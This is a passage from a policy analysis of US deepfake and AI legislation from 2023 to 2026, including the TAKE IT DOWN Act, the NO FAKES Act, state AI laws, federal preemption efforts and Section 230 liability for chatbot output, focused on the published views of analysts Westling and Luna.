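Reddit's ban is a better example of adaptation. Websites can refuse to host this material, and social norms against making it can strengthen. But the pictures can still circulate on other sites after one bans them, and a victim can't wait several years for norms to change. The adaptation argument therefore gives little reason to oppose a law on intimate images. Westling seems to have accepted this by 2025, since Westling doesn't use the argument in the assessment of the TAKE IT DOWN Act below.

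### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became federal law on 19 May 2025 (Rosen 2025). The first of its two main parts makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images of an identifiable person. An AI image counts if it is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person, according to the statutory text quoted in Brown's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. The test is how the image looks, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed it was real.

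The second part is a notice-and-takedown system. A victim sends the platform a signed request that includes a statement of good faith. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce this duty, so victims can't use the Act to sue a platform that ignores them. Platforms had one year to set up the process, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations*, so the duty has applied since 19 May 2026.

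Westling's most detailed assessment of any deepfake law is the American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, from spring 2025, when the Senate had passed the bill and the House had not yet voted. (A press release from the American Action Forum names Westling as the author.) Westling did not oppose punishing people who post these images. The criticisms were about what the bill would make platforms do:

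- **Criminal liability.** A court might hold a platform guilty of publishing what its users posted, because Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law. Westling wanted the bill to exclude this.
- **False requests.** Little would stop someone from impersonating a victim or reporting a lawful picture. Westling suggested letting the person who posted it appeal.
- **Copies.** Platforms would not know which efforts were "reasonable". Many recognize copies by a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and people have ways to get around hash filters. Westling suggested protecting platforms that use certain hashing technologies.
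- **Encryption.** A messaging service with end-to-end encryption can't see what its users send, so it could search for copies only by breaking the encryption. Westling suggested exempting such services from that duty.

Westling approved of leaving enforcement to the FTC, arguing that private lawsuits would make platforms even more cautious, but warned that the FTC might use the law as a pretext to punish companies for unrelated moderation decisions. Congress enacted the Senate's text without these changes.

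The point about criminal liability is the least convincing. The crime requires publishing the material knowingly, and Westling's reading depends on the claim that a platform that moderates is generally treated as knowing about everything on its service. In the 2020 article on the EARN IT Act, Westling wrote that a platform unaware of child sexual abuse material could not be guilty of illegally transporting it.

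The objection about false requests is much stronger, and other critics share it. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls the system "an open invitation for powerful people" to get content they dislike removed. Miers accepts that intimate-image abuse is a serious harm but still calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". They mainly object to the incentives. A platform has two days to decide on a reported image, and it risks a penalty for keeping the image but almost nothing for deleting a lawful one.

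Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* defends the Act by arguing that it closes gaps in state law and that quick removal is central to stopping the spread of the images. Criminal law alone can't do this, because by the time a court convicts the person who posted a picture, other people may have copied it many times. Without the Act, Section 230 often leaves a victim dependent on the platform's goodwill.

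Both sides could accept some version of Westling's proposed appeal. If the picture stays down while the platform reviews the appeal, the victim loses little and someone who posted a lawful picture has a way to get it restored. But an appeal that automatically restored the picture unless the victim went to court would help abusers. The aim is less disputed. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, describes nearly universal agreement that the practice must stop, and sees enforcement as the hard part.

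### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal intellectual property right in their own voice and visual likeness. People could sue those who, without permission, distribute a digital replica of them, meaning a realistic computer-generated version of their voice or appearance. They could also sue over certain products and services that produce such replicas (Byte Back, 2026). The bill excludes uses such as news reporting, parody and criticism. It would preempt state laws on digital replicas, except those that existed on 2 January 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

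The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026, although three Republican senators raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The bill had not become law as of August. Westling does not appear to have published a signed view on it.

The case for the bill is that likeness rights currently depend on which state a person lives in. Bennett (2026), general counsel of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, calls this a structural gap in American law in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*. The problem also affects people who aren't actors. The sponsors' announcement, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, cites a school athletic director in the Baltimore area who used AI to fake a recording of the principal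 making racist remarks. Police arrested the athletic director under existing law, but the bill would also give the principal a federal claim for damages.

Critics think the right is far too broad. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the bill a licensing regime that would block a wide range of lawful speech along with malicious fakes. It also says some of the bill's political supporters openly want to use it against misinformation that embarrasses them. FIRE, writing about the 2025 version, noted that the right could last for up to 70 years after death, and imagined a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages because a video looked too real. In a policy sheet from R Street (2019), Westling and Duan had listed teachers bringing historical figures to life among the benefits of deepfakes.

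The 2026 bill includes something like the appeal that Westling wanted in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If a platform removes a post, the person who posted it can file a counter-notice explaining why the post is lawful, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. A platform that chooses to restore the post must then wait at least 14 days, and can't restore it if the complainant sues. This gives some protection against false complaints, but the platform doesn't have to restore the post, and a two-week wait could keep a political parody offline through the last days of a campaign.

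## 2023 to 2026: state AI laws, federal preemption and liability for AI output

Besides deepfakes, state and White House measures on AI since 2023 have dealt with discriminatory hiring software and dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Westling does not appear to have published a signed view on the best-known measures: President Biden's 2023 executive order, Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 1047, the 2025 moratorium and President Trump's AI policy. Westling's known signed texts on AI don't discuss catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI.

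The closest evidence of Westling's views on these topics is a pair of American Action Forum articles by Westling's former colleague Angela Luna, one on Trump's AI Action Plan and one on Section 230. In both, Luna favors laws against specific harms, as Westling did for deepfakes, but attributing the rest of Luna's views to Westling would be a guess.

### Biden's order, Colorado and SB 1047

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests and other critical information with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024). It also directed federal agencies to set standards for safety and testing. R Street, Westling's former employer, complained in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that the White House was making AI policy on its own while Congress struggled to legislate. Trump repealed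 the order after returning to office in 2025.

Colorado followed with a law that requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025). A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to take reasonable steps to stop it from marking down older people. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024 but warned in a statement that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Legislators later postponed the law's start over concerns about the burden on developers, as S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) reports.

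SB 1047 addressed much larger dangers. It would have applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million, and used more than a set amount of computing power, to train a model. Fortune (2024) reported that these companies would have had to test and monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

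R Street welcomed the veto. In *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, it objected that the bill treated "the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky". It wanted lawmakers to look at particular uses of AI and act where they create "provable risks". In their 2019 policy sheet, Westling and Duan had similarly asked Congress to target people who make harmful deepfakes rather than the technology.

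The argument is weaker for weapons than for deepfakes. If Congress waits to see what harm deepfakes do, some people will suffer in the meantime, but Congress can still pass a law afterward. If it waits for an AI-assisted biological attack, a great many people could die. Testing the models can also provide evidence of the risk without a disaster, and SB 1047 would have required such testing. R Street's point about cost is stronger, since a state could impose expensive duties on developers to prevent something that never happens.

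California later passed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Brookings sees the law as a way to collect evidence for future regulation, which partly answers the complaint that legislators were acting on hypothetical risks.

### The 2025 moratorium

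In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped most of this state activity. The bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Supporters wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, made a related economic argument about what society gives up when companies spend resources complying with new state and local rules.

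The moratorium would also have affected laws on deepfakes. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) lists laws on harms from generative AI among the five areas of existing state law that the moratorium might have voided. A state would probably have had to stop enforcing a ban on AI-generated election fakes because the ban singles out AI, but a law against faking a candidate's words by any means would have had a much better chance. Westling had long preferred laws that target the harm and not the technology, and that choice could have decided whether a state law survived.

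The original provision's main problem was that it would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws without supplying federal ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie thinks Congress could usefully start with national security risks, but calls preempting every state law "likely unnecessary for now". The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

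Westling's current employer, ICLE, has argued for a federal moratorium in *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, but that is not evidence of Westling's own view.

### The Forum's article on the AI Action Plan

Trump released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote. It lists 103 federal policy actions, including directing agencies to find and remove rules that could slow AI development. It also proposes limiting federal AI funding for states with restrictive laws. In the American Action Forum article on the plan, Luna welcomes this direction but thinks the plan can't achieve much unless Congress acts.

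Luna argues against separate state rules because conflicting laws would leave small businesses unsure of their duties, raise their costs and give them fewer tools to choose from. Luna writes that almost every small business now uses AI, for instance in marketing or finance. State legislators introduced around 700 AI bills in 2024, but legislatures pass only a fraction of the bills introduced, so the count is a poor measure of how many conflicting laws a business would face.

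Luna's 17 percent figure for compliance costs, which would include the cost of obeying a single federal law, is no better supported. Luna attributes it only to "one study" and doesn't say which systems or legal duties the study covered. Most of the small businesses Luna describes buy AI tools built by other companies, so they would bear the cost only if developers passed it on.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes that state AI laws form a patchwork. It reviewed the laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus on values such as transparency, safety and accountability. This weakens Luna's argument but doesn't refute it, because states with the same aims can still impose different requirements. New York's RAISE Act, as ICLE describes it, would make developers of frontier models hire outside auditors. A company that had published a safety framework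 to satisfy California would still have to pay for the New York audit.

Luna is more convincing on the limits of presidential power. The plan doesn't preempt any state law, and Luna argues that only Congress can create a lasting national framework. Biden's order, for example, lasted only until Trump revoked it.

For that framework, Luna prefers a light touch with "targeted safeguards" over uniform national standards or a risk-based system focused on uses like hiring, lending and criminal justice. Luna doesn't discuss Colorado's law, but a targeted safeguard for hiring software could look a lot like it.

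The article says the first step is to identify where safeguards are most needed, but it doesn't identify those areas. Neither does Westling's 2020 letter to the House. Without such a list, it is hard to tell which state protections Congress would replace under Luna's proposal and which it would simply remove.

### Whether general laws would be enough

Opponents of preemption worry mainly about this gap. When House Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, Nicole Alvarez (2025) argued against it for the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that preempting state laws without a federal system of accountability would in effect give big technology companies sweeping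 immunity (MacKenzie, *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230's Mistakes*).

Luna points out that general laws still apply to AI, so "immunity" is too strong a word. For instance, job applicants rejected by an employer's software because of their race can sue under civil-rights law even if the statute doesn't mention software.

But the applicants first have to find out that software rejected them. A state could require employers to tell them, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked such a law because it regulates automated decisions. A law against fraud also doesn't make a developer check whether its model can help someone design a weapon. General laws work best when victims know who harmed them and can sue afterward, and they do much less to make companies look for dangers in advance.

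Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means. The safest reading is that such a law doesn't single out AI. SB 53 clearly does, but other laws are harder to classify. If a state added "including by means of AI" to an old impersonation statute, a court might treat the statute as general because it still covers human impersonators, or it might decide that the new words target AI. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the laws it means to preserve.

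### Liability for what a chatbot writes

Even a fully general law does little for a victim if Section 230 blocks the lawsuit. Luna's other article, *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* (American Action Forum), is about whether the statute's protection from liability for other people's content also covers text generated by a company's own AI model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local accountant, and it falsely replies that she went to prison for embezzlement. Courts ask whether the company behind the chatbot made a "material contribution" to the unlawful content, which here means contributing to the false accusation itself. Providing a neutral tool that somebody else used to make the accusation would not be enough.

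Luna explains that the reply depends on the user's prompt, the training data and the model's design, so several people may have contributed to it. If the user told the chatbot to write a story about the accountant going to prison, the user supplied the accusation. If the chatbot repeated a newspaper's mistake, the accusation came from the newspaper, although the chatbot may have reworded it. The chatbot may also have made up the accusation, which AI developers call a hallucination.

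The argument for immunity is that the developer only provides the tool. Other people wrote the training data and the user wrote the prompt, so the developer did not create the answer. The argument against is that the chatbot composes new text rather than just displaying what others have written. Luna gives the example of AI search engines, which choose what is relevant from several sources and combine it into an answer, sometimes distorting the originals.

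The case for immunity looks weak when a chatbot invents an accusation. Section 230 would treat the claim that the accountant went to prison as another person's content only if someone else had supplied it, and neither the user nor the people who wrote the training data did. The case is stronger when the chatbot accurately quotes a website, since that is closer to what an ordinary search engine does.

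The law is not settled, however. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) surveys the scholarship. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers Section 230 deeply ambiguous and thinks courts could read it as barring most lawsuits or far fewer. Kaminski and Jones show that the law could attribute AI output to the tool, the user or the developer. They want policymakers to decide first which values to protect.

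Congress could settle the matter either way. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Critics said it would damage innovation and American competitiveness. Brown (2026) similarly warns in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding generative AI could deprive consumers of useful tools. Carson, by contrast, urged Congress not to give broad and almost unchangeable immunity to an industry it doesn't yet understand, in testimony published in the Institute for Family Studies' *Learning From Section 230*.

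Luna argues that Congress should pass laws on specific, well-defined harms, such as deepfakes, while courts work out the broader question, rather than adopt a blanket exclusion or a blanket immunity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is one such law. Luna's position is more cautious than the one the American Action Forum took in an earlier Supreme Court brief, which argued that Section 230 protects platforms when they recommend other people's content.

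But Luna's approach doesn't help the accountant. Defamation is already a well-defined harm with its own body of law, and she needs to know whether Section 230 stops her from using that law against the company. The answer is especially important to supporters of light-touch regulation, because they rely on existing law to deal with harms from AI. If courts gave chatbots broad immunity, much of that law would no longer apply to the companies that build them.

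### Preemption after the moratorium

In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and asked Republicans in Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill or pass it separately. The attempt to use the defense bill failed. A leaked draft executive order would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Reason, 2025). In December, Trump signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

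The White House followed in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress that would stop states from regulating AI development itself. The recommendations would also stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. If a scammer cloned a voice to steal money, the victim could still sue the scammer, but state law could not make the company behind the cloning tool pay. That is a serious limit when the scammer is abroad or anonymous. It could also protect a company that had ignored an obvious way to make its tool safer.

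The administration's approach to the most advanced models changed somewhat in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. On 2 June, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary review process for certain models. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), was relieved that companies would not need advance approval, unlike drug makers.

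Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would create national rules as well as preempt state ones. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

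This disagreement is narrower than the one over the moratorium. Someone who accepts strong federal rules for frontier models can still object if the same bill preempts state laws on subjects those rules don't cover. Congress could preempt only the state laws that its own rules replace. That would spare frontier developers conflicting safety duties and leave a law like Colorado's in force.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption law. States can therefore still enforce their AI laws unless a court blocks one or a more specific federal statute overrides it. Section 230, for example, overrode California's rules for platforms on election deepfakes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that states have kept passing new AI laws despite Trump's December 2025 order.
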